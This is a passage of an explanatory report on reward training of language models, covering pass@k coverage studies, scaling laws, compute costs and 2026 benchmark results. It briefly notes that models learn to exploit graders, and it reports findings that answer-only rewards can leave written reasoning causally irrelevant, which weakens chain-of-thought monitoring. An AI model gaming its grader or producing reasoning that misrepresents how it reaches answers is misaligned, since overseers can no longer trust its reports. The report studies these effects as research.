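| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
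| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the useful learning happened in the first 150 steps. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on unseen ones, while coverage of the unseen problems fell by more than 4 points. With 128 problems per step, the model had gone through its training set about 29 times by the end.

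The same pattern held for individual problems. One base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 questions at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one the base model had missed.

To check whether the base models were guessing, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

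The researchers then measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. The solutions resembled those the base model was most likely to write, which suggests that training selected existing solutions rather than produced new ones, but the researchers tested only two problems.

Distillation, by contrast, did increase coverage. A 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning scored well above its base model at every $k$, which shows that the test can detect such a gain.

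Yue and colleagues suggest that reward training stays close to the base model because language offers too many options to search at random. A Go program can start from random play and still find good moves, but a language model that started from random text would never earn a reward. Reward training therefore has to rely on the patterns the model already learned from existing text, and attempts that stray far from those patterns usually fail. Their paper was a best-paper runner-up at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

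Even if reward training only selects existing abilities, it could still raise scores considerably. After 450 training steps, the trained model solved 28.3% of the unseen problems in one attempt, while the base model could solve 69.1% within 256 attempts. Closing that gap would more than double the trained model's single-attempt score without adding any new ability.

### The reply from longer training

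Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA replied a month later with *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They argued that earlier studies had stopped training too soon and relied too much on mathematics, on which base models had already been trained heavily. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following, and periodically replaced the reference copy, as DeepSeek had. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed to solve in any number of attempts. Coverage rose most where the starting model was weakest.

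The training started from a distilled model that had already learned from R1's reasoning, not from a strict base model, so the result shows what long reward training can add to a small reasoning model.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) tested ProRL's model on nine kinds of puzzle and found that coverage grew on some, including a graph-colouring task, and shrank on others. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL's model solved 28% of questions with one attempt and the starting model solved 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model reached 40% and ProRL's model 30%. Across six pairs of starting and trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, training preserved at least 93% of what the starting model could solve, but the losses outnumbered the gains.

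NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains from ProRL's longer training shrank after thousands of steps and that performance sometimes began to fall. NVIDIA next tried sampling more attempts per question. Yue and colleagues had also seen a small benefit from increasing the number of attempts from 8 to 32, though the base model still scored higher at large $k$.

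In another reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues repeated the pass@k experiments and concluded that reward training can extend what a model can solve in both maths and programming. They argue in part that a correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning, and that comparisons can change if only sound reasoning counts. This is a fair criticism of large-$k$ results in maths, where answers are often short numbers, but it is harder to apply to Yue and colleagues' programming results.

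Some of the evidence on each side is weaker than it looks. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a clear lead as $k$ rose, and took this as a sign of new reasoning patterns. But it stopped at $k = 16$, and the curves in Yue and colleagues' experiments usually cross at higher values. On the other side, Verma cancelled a longer training run after a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and its trained version solved 19. The difference was only one problem, and Verma had not tried ProRL's recipe, which was needed to test the claim.

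### Why coverage rises on some tasks and falls on others

By 2026 the two sets of findings no longer looked contradictory. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on the same 48,000 maths problems. The most common pattern, especially in mathematics, was that pass@1 rose and pass@1,024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had reported.

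In contrast, both models' coverage rose on BoxNet, a planning puzzle in which robot arms move boxes to their targets. Qwen's pass@1,024 rose from 34% to 51% and its pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9%, while Gemma's pass@1 fell. On AIME 2025, the same training raised one model's coverage and lowered the other's. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction of its change on a set of programming contests. Whether reward training widens coverage seems to depend on the base model, the training problems and the test.

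Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after training, using 16 answers per question from each version. They used a language model to sort the answers by strategy, such as searching every possibility or simplifying a formula. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies, and the trained model used one of those three in all 16 answers.

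But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one case, the base model always compared every pair of positions in a text, while the trained model used a faster binary search in 11 of its 16 answers. This is the most direct evidence that training changes how a model solves problems, but it is weak evidence that training created new methods, because a base model that uses a method 3% of the time has a 61% chance of not using it in 16 answers.

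Cheng and colleagues also built a mathematical model in which training can only change how often a language model chooses each strategy from a fixed list. Coverage at $N$ attempts depends mostly on problems whose chance of success is around $1/N$. It rises if training favours a rare strategy that those problems need, and falls if training suppresses that strategy. Wider coverage could therefore come from selection alone. But because the mathematical model assumes a fixed list, it can't show that real training never adds strategies.

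### Overtraining and the loss of variety

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, traced much of the lost coverage to the choice of problems that keep receiving updates. If $p$ is the chance of solving a problem on one attempt, the benefit to pass@k from a small increase in $p$ is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

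For $k = 256$ this is 256 when $p = 0$ and less than a trillionth when $p = 1/8$. Training software typically samples 8 attempts per problem. If one of them succeeds, the model can probably already solve the problem within 256 attempts, and further training on it adds almost nothing to coverage. That training also shifts the model toward the solutions it already produces most often, which makes rarer solutions to other problems less likely.

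They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes through a set of maths problems. The share of problems it solved on at least 7 of 8 attempts rose from 16% to 64%, so most of the later training was on problems from which the model had little left to learn. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, but pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Yue and colleagues' model, trained for 29 passes, may have been affected in the same way.

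Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so the total fell. A model can therefore start solving new problems even when its total falls.

When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all 8 attempts had failed, its coverage rose above the base model's on the harder tests. Ordinary GRPO gives no training signal in this case, because it subtracts the group's average score and every attempt has the same score. Chen and colleagues instead gave each wrong attempt a score of −1 without subtracting the average, so training made all of the failed attempts less likely. Since this doesn't show the model a correct solution and can only move probability towards alternatives that already had some, even this gain looks more like selecting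 existing abilities than adding new ones.

A refined version of the method gives most weight to problems with no observed success. Its pass@256 matched or beat the base model's on all four tests. The advantage was less than half a point on three of them. On the fourth, AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30. The method's pass@1 was somewhat lower than GRPO's.

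### Adding solutions from a teacher

If a model never solves a problem, someone can show it how. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined reward training with a small number of solutions written by a stronger model. They worked in three rounds, each with three steps:

1. Sample 256 attempts per problem to find the ones that the model solves only rarely or not at all.
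2. Train the model to imitate the teacher's solutions to 20 to 43 problems near that edge.
3. Run ordinary GRPO on a range of problems hard enough to be useful but easy enough to produce some successes.

The new method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had failed to solve 538 problems within 256 attempts. After training with the new method, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 they had previously solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

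These are the largest gains in coverage among the 2026 studies, but reward alone didn't produce them. A few dozen worked solutions may have taught the model new methods, as distillation does on a larger scale, and GRPO may then have made those methods reliable. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes the same pattern in several other projects, where models gain knowledge through imitation and reward training selects among the available options.

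The starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models, a distilled version of R1, scored 0% on a single attempt at AIME 2024, although DeepSeek had reported 86%. Something in the setup, perhaps a tight length limit, probably kept the model from finishing its answers. It may have been able to solve some of the "unsolved" problems if allowed longer answers.

### What changed inside the network

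Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for new abilities in the network's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity into features that people can often interpret, and tracked the same features across 13 snapshots of a 1.5-billion-parameter model during training. Only about ten features changed much. The ones that grew stronger related to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step, and the ones that weakened had more to do with the content of the problem.

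They then strengthened those features artificially in the untrained model. Its accuracy under strict marking, which required the answer in the right format, rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Accuracy changed only modestly when formatting didn't matter. Much of the apparent gain from short training therefore came from putting answers in a form the marking program could read.

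A further experiment with a maths-focused model of the same size used 29 GSM8K problems that the trained model got right but the base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token. The base model solved 23.5% of them on one random attempt, 60% within 4, 91% within 16, and all 29 within 64, so training hadn't made any of them solvable for the first time.

These problems were easy, and the base model already solved nearly a quarter of them on one random try, so the result is little evidence about problems that a base model almost never solves. Du and colleagues also found some improvement beyond formatting when they trained for another 2,000 steps, with accuracy regardless of format rising from 30.0% to 40.8%. Formatting improved first and reasoning more slowly, so studies of short training runs are likely to find mostly formatting gains.

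### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A trained model might also improve without using the reasoning it writes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting the reasoning short at each token and forcing the model to answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's final answer after the first $k$ tokens of reasoning, and $p_T$ its probability after all $T$ tokens. Their measure of causal importance is

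$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. If the answer is just as likely before the reasoning as after it, every term is zero and the reasoning made no difference.

Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the answer. The causal importance of the model's reasoning to its answer fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. It also became harder on 17 tasks for another model to reach the same answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. On matrix puzzles, for example, the model got more answers right while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

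To confirm that the model didn't need the reasoning, they trained it again to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended low, this worked about as well as training with reasoning. On the other tasks, training with reasoning gave accuracy about 18 points higher. This fits the theory that written steps help only when a computation is too long for a single pass. It also means some of the gains from reward training don't come from improvements in the written reasoning.

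Fairly small changes to training can reduce the problem. Adding a reward for either measure improved both without lowering accuracy. On eight tasks where reasoning had become useless, training on 64 solutions from a stronger model before the reward training raised accuracy and increased causal importance from about 0.05 to 0.4. Developers who want to monitor a model through its chain of thought can train the chain to be informative, but they can't assume that rewarding correct answers alone will make it so.

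### *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) is the best-known criticism of reasoning models. It compared them with similar models that answered without long reasoning, for example DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

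The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds failed completely. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. Many commentators took these results as proof that the models' reasoning was an imitation.

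The first widely read reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), found faults in the tests. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet models scored zero for not solving them. Long Hanoi solutions could also exceed the output limit, since $n$ disks take $2^n - 1$ moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, the models did well.

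*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a follow-up by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, supported part of each side's case. With the impossible puzzles removed, models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers. But they still failed at the Tower of Hanoi with around eight disks. Eight disks take only 255 moves, so the output limit can't be the reason.

A small, steady error rate can make a model's accuracy collapse suddenly as puzzles get longer. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time completes 255 moves (eight disks) without an error 8% of the time and 1,023 moves (ten disks) almost never. At 99.9% per move, the figures are 77% and 36%. Such an error rate doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

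Suppose a base model gets each step of a 100-step task right 80% of the time. Its chance of completing the task is about two in ten billion, so no practical number of attempts would be likely to produce a success. If reward training raises the figure to 99% per step, the model completes the task 37% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but in practice it could not complete the whole task. For forecasts about agents, which need to complete long jobs, selecting existing abilities could therefore be nearly as important as adding new ones.

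Apple's results also date from early 2025. METR's later measurements on long software tasks show that the collapse Apple reported was not a lasting limit on such systems, at least when they can use tools and check their work.

### What small open models can show

Most of these studies used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, because the test requires both the base model and its trained version, plus hundreds of attempts per problem. Leading companies rarely release their base models, but DeepSeek published the parameters of both V3-Base and R1-Zero.

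Small models are useful for studying mechanisms. Experiments on them show that a higher pass@1 does not prove a new ability, that repeating solved problems can reduce variety, and that correct answers can come with useless reasoning. But they are a poor guide to how much a much larger training run can add. Yue and colleagues' 450-step run used 460,800 attempts, and Cheng and colleagues' main runs used about 1.6 million. In January 2025, R1-Zero's training had already used about 5.3 million, on a far larger model with longer answers.

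The choice of base models may also favour the view that reward training selects existing abilities. Most of the studies include Qwen2.5, which came out in September 2024, after AIME 2024 was held. Its training text could include some of the test questions, or reasoning written by other models, and either would make a base model look more capable at large $k$.

Nearly all the experiments also score a single written answer. An agent that runs a program or searches the web gets information that was not in its training text, and reward training can reinforce attempts that use it. Yue and colleagues suggested that this kind of interaction might overcome the limits they found. Their result therefore applies most clearly to models that answer without tools, while the forecasts depend mainly on agents.

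## How far reward training scales, and where it falls short (2025 to 2026)

Experiments on small open models can't show how much a leading company would gain by spending a hundred times more on reward training. Companies could estimate the gains from more next-token training using the curves published by Kaplan, Hoffmann and their colleagues, but there was no comparable public curve for reward training until October 2025.

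### A scaling law with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the problem (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour). Most of their runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems. Every 100 steps they gave the model 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each, and recorded the share of attempts that succeeded. This pass rate followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

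$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent on reward training, $R_0$ is the pass rate before it starts, and $A$ is a ceiling that the pass rate approaches but never reaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs.

For example, suppose the values are $R_0 = 0.2$, $A = 0.6$, $B = 1$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}000$ GPU-hours, all invented. After 10,000 GPU-hours the denominator is 2, so the model has made half of the possible gain of 0.4 and its pass rate is 0.40. After 40,000 the denominator is 1.25 and the pass rate is 0.52. After 160,000 the pass rate is 0.58. The first quadrupling of compute adds 12 percentage points and the second adds about 6, and further compute could add little more than 2 in total. With $B = 2$ the model would reach 0.58 after only 40,000 GPU-hours.

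The main test of the formula was a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours, in which a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. This helps anyone planning a training run, but the prediction covered only a doubling of compute, which is a small increase on a logarithmic scale.

The ceiling depended on the training recipe, sometimes on seemingly trivial details. Khatri and colleagues used one program to write the attempts and another to update the model, and rounding errors made the two compute slightly different probabilities for each token. Doing the last layer's arithmetic more precisely raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs of their final recipe differed by only about 0.02. Dropping problems once the model solved them on 90% of attempts also raised the ceiling, which fits the evidence that overtraining on solved problems does little good. However,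 when they reversed individual choices in the final recipe, most of the changes affected how fast the model improved and hardly moved the ceiling.

Longer chains of thought and bigger models also helped. Raising the length limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 slowed early progress but allowed higher final performance. A much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much reward-training compute. If a company's results level off, it may therefore have reached the limit of its recipe or its base model, and could still make progress by changing either.

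All these fits use scores on held-back problems from the same collection as the training problems. In runs that used few problems per update, those scores kept rising while scores on other tests stalled, so the curve can look healthy even when the model isn't improving more broadly.

### Whether the curve bends

Other developers have described their gains with a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

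$$R(C) = R_0 + b\,\log(C/C_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $b$ is the slope and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is the compute at which the line passes through $R_0$. This log-linear law has no ceiling, and if anyone extended the line far enough it would give pass rates above 100%. With $b = 0.087$ and $C_{\text{ref}}$ at about 1,000 GPU-hours, it matches the invented sigmoid for a long way:

| GPU-hours | Sigmoid law | Log-linear law |
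|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 40,000 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 160,000 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 640,000 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

Someone who stopped measuring at 40,000 GPU-hours would have no way to choose between the two laws, although they imply very different futures.

Cheng and colleagues ran into this problem with real data. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps of two runs with their 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and both fitted about equally well. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute. After step 200, the run on maths problems alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on maths and programming levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. The predictions held up well on maths tests and on the average of five tests, but less well on individual coding and planning tests.

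The fitted ceilings were not very reliable. For one programming test, the ceiling was 48.5% when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured the same run in training steps. On AIME 2024, the maths-only run had a fitted ceiling of 36%, yet the same base model scored 63% after learning to imitate solutions from a larger Qwen model, so 36% was a limit of that training method rather than of the network. Forecasters can't tell from the early part of a curve where reward training will stop.

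### How long companies can keep adding compute

A company's budget can limit reward training long before its model nears a performance ceiling. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had used about ten times as much compute to train o3 by reward as it had for o1, and released o3 four months after o1. Reward training could keep growing that fast only while it used a small share of total training compute, which was growing about fourfold per year. Once it made up most of the total, it could grow no faster than the total did. If reward training started at a hundredth of the total, tenfold growth every four months would bring it level with the total in about ten months.

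Nobody outside the companies knew how much compute reward training used to begin with. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-R1's reward training used about 20% as much compute as its base model had, while Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for R1-Zero. Epoch AI also warned that companies might run short of suitable problems, or have to spend heavily on experiments to find out which problems and rewards work.

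The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord was more pessimistic in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* He compared the two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Multiplying test-time compute by 100 raised the AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, but multiplying reward-training compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reward training is half as steep, so it would need 10,000 times the compute to match the gain from 100 times the compute at test time. OpenAI's chart for o3 fits this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% as compute increased by a factor of 10,000.

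Ord then estimated how much more reward training it would take to match the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That gain took about 100 times as much next-token training. Earlier estimates equated it with 1,000 times as much test-time compute, which by Ord's exchange rate means a million times as much reward training.

Such poor returns had been worthwhile because reward training started with so little compute. If it grows from 1% to 10% of the compute used for next-token training, total training compute rises by only 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 units to 11. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had already reached equal amounts in July 2025. Ord thought one or two more jumps were possible, but that cheap growth would then end and companies would have to rely on longer chains of thought, which cost money every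 time someone uses the model.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepted much of this but doubted the factor of 10,000. That figure comes from a handful of points on charts whose horizontal axes had no numbers, for models built when OpenAI had little reason to make reward training efficient. Better algorithms can change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the final recipe's slope was more than twice as steep as that of DeepSeek's version of GRPO, though at a much smaller scale. Reward training also makes some long tasks possible that the earlier model couldn't do however many extra tokens it used, so no ratio between reward training and extra tokens applies to those tasks.

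Epoch AI also argued that high running costs don't last. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, its own collection of very hard maths problems, took 43 million tokens with a model from April 2025 and 5 million with one from December 2025. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell to about a third. Epoch AI's very rough estimate is that the cost of a given ability falls 5 to 10 times per year, although benchmarks may overstate the ability of the small, cheap models that make this possible.

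These figures suggest that raw compute matters less than falling costs. By Ord's exchange rate, fourfold growth in reward training is equivalent to doubling test-time compute each year. A 5- to 10-fold fall in costs is worth considerably more. Companies also kept spending. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, reported that the leading developers were intensely focused on adding compute for reward training and credited it with major gains. Progress in 2026 did not slow as Ord's argument might suggest, but without the companies' own figures it is hard to tell how much of that progress came from compute.

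### What carries over from mathematics

If reward training on maths made a model better at reasoning in general, a shortage of checkable tasks elsewhere wouldn't matter much. Cheng and colleagues tested their Qwen and Gemma models on 14 benchmarks outside maths, before and after training both on the same maths problems. Some of the results, in per cent:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
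|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.8 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 60.2 |

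Qwen improved on eight of the 14 tests and got worse on six. Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. On eight tests, one model improved while the other got worse, so the effect of maths training on other work depends heavily on the model.

Some of the losses look like bad habits. One ToolUse question asked for five facts about axolotls. Before training, Qwen made the one correct request to the tool and stopped. After training, it made the same request but kept writing, invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the request, so it scored zero. Extra length is harmless in a maths solution, where only the final answer counts. In another case, the trained model accepted a claim that one magazine had started before another, although a date in the background text contradicted it.

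Cheng and colleagues explain changes in coverage with a mathematical model that also applies here. Training improves performance on a different task only if the strategies it favours also suit that task.

When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 maths problems, Qwen scored 46.2% on the AIME 2024 maths test, compared with 33.1% after the same number of steps on maths problems alone. Surprisingly, this was a bigger improvement than on any of the programming tests. Leading companies train on far broader mixtures, so their models probably suffer less from one-sided training. But these companies can add only tasks whose results they have some way to score.

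### Training without an automatic check

Researchers have tried to get around that condition, for example by having another model grade the work against written criteria. Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI thought this could work in areas such as legal writing and financial modelling, where good work is easy to recognise even though nobody can prove it correct. But the grader's judgement limits the training, and models learn to exploit graders.

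*Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that uses questions with one reference answer each and needs no grader or checking program. The model writes some reasoning, and the software then calculates how probable each token of the reference answer is after that reasoning. Reasoning that makes the answer more probable gets a higher reward.

How the token probabilities are combined matters a great deal. Suppose an answer has ten tokens. Without reasoning, the model gives nine easy ones a probability of 0.99 each and the difficult one 0.01. Good reasoning raises the difficult token to 0.50 but lowers the easy ones slightly, to 0.93. The ordinary average drops from 0.892 to 0.887, so it would reward the useful reasoning less than no reasoning. The geometric mean (the tenth root of the product) rises from 0.63 to 0.87. Wang and colleagues found that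 training on the ordinary average did make a model's reasoning shrink into short, repetitive text. The geometric mean avoided this, as did giving extra weight to tokens that were difficult for the model.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the best version averaged 56.2% on nine tests, compared with 46.0% for the same model trained to imitate the reference answers directly. Most of the gain came from a few tests. The score on GSM8K's grade-school maths problems rose from 29% to 76%, but scores rose by less than one point on two tests of factual knowledge and one test of instruction-following.

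All nine tests have answers that a program can score, so the experiment doesn't show that the method improves essays or business plans. The method also stays close to prediction, because the reward again measures how well the model predicts existing text. That is a sensible target for a question with one right answer, but an essay question has many good answers, and the method would reward reasoning that leads towards the one in the training data.

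### Mathematics and paid work in 2026

If reward training works because answers are easy to check, models should have improved faster at mathematics than at ordinary jobs, and in 2026 they did. FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored under 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later reached about 75%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 88%. In September, OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra, which had also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

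Proofs of better-known problems followed. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to hard problems. The release included a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, came in November. Barnett's estimate of a 3 in 5 chance of superhuman theorem-proving by the end of 2027 looked bold in early 2025 but looks cautious as of December 2026.

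Models score lower on paid work. For the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, while GPT-6 Astra, which scored 98% on Tier 4, was at about 21%.

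In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard they expect of people. The leading models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the available marks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

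| Test | Who or what judges the result | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | A program | 98% (GPT-6 Astra) | 88% (Fable 5) |
| Epoch AI's own work, share of marks | Its staff | 65% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 82% (Fable 5.2) |
| Remote Labor Index, share of projects | Comparison with a professional's work | about 21% (GPT-6 Astra) | 41.3% (Fable 5.2) |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because a model can earn most of the marks for a report that nobody would publish. Epoch AI's test also covers the work of only one small research organisation with demanding editors. But the ranking of the companies is informative. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but 17 points apart on Epoch AI's real tasks. The models have uneven strengths even among checkable subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math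 benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra a record 170 on the maths version of the index, but 164 on the software version, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The business professor Ethan Mollick calls this unevenness "jagged AGI", according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

### Why fuzzy tasks lag

A fuzzy task is one with no cheap, automatic way to check the result. Barnett had expected such tasks to lag because people have written down little of the skill they require and feedback is slow and expensive. Mathematics has neither problem, since its literature is enormous and a proof checker can grade millions of attempts.

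The 2026 results fit this explanation well, but freelance projects also differ from maths problems in other ways, including the number of requirements. A client may want a video with the right length, format and logo, and no spelling mistakes. If a project has 20 such requirements and the agent has a 95% chance of meeting each one, it meets all of them only 36% of the time. Greater reliability would close that part of the gap without any new way to grade quality.

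Another part of the gap comes from the benchmarks. Hong and colleagues note that benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade and set the difficulty just beyond what current models can do, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. As a result, high scores overstate what the models can do in ordinary work. This doesn't explain the models' results on unsolved mathematics problems, because no one could have trained them on the answers.

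Hong's observations of the models at work support Barnett's account more directly. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also chose their own output over better work by people. A model that can't tell which of two reports is better is a poor grader for training in report writing, which makes it harder for a company to replace human graders with AI ones.

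Despite the lag, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about 13 months, so the 2.5% score of October 2025 was not a lasting limit.

### The case that something is missing

Some researchers think more tasks and more compute won't be enough, because language models lack abilities that people have. They disagree about which ability matters most.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the case for learning on the job in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). New employees are often not much use at first, but become valuable over several months as they absorb context and learn from mistakes. A language model's parameters stay fixed after release, so a user's correction is soon lost unless someone writes it down. Patel later changed his mind about how much this limitation would hold AI back.

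The usual reply is that a person or the model itself can write it down. Since GPT-3, language models have been able to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt, and an agent can keep notes for later sessions. Writing things down works well for facts and instructions, but less well for skills that people can't put into words, which are also missing from the training text.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, went further on Patel's podcast in September 2025, arguing that a language model learns what a person would say but never finds out what actually happens, so it has no goal and nothing to correct it. This is an accurate description of a predictive model but a less accurate one of a reasoning model, which is rewarded for results, though only on tasks its developer has prepared and only until training ends.

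People also learn from far less experience. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* uses driving as an example. Florida requires learners to drive 50 supervised hours, which at 30 miles an hour comes to 1,500 miles. Waymo's self-driving cars, which don't run on a language model, have driven more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a teenager has already spent 16 years learning to see and move, and Waymo's total includes all the miles its cars drove after they were good enough to carry passengers. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, suggests that people may be better only at learning what matters in a human world, rather than at learning in general. For example, inborn intuitions about faces are little help in predicting how a protein folds.

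Yann LeCun doubts that text alone can produce a good world model, meaning an internal model that lets an agent predict the results of its actions. He left Meta to build systems that learn from video and from acting. The evidence on language models is mixed. Researchers trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that its internal activity represented the board, though it had never been shown one. Another group trained networks to give nearly perfect driving directions in New York, then found that the street map implied by those directions was full of impossible routes. A model can therefore perform well with an inaccurate map, though these networks did worse when they had to take detours.

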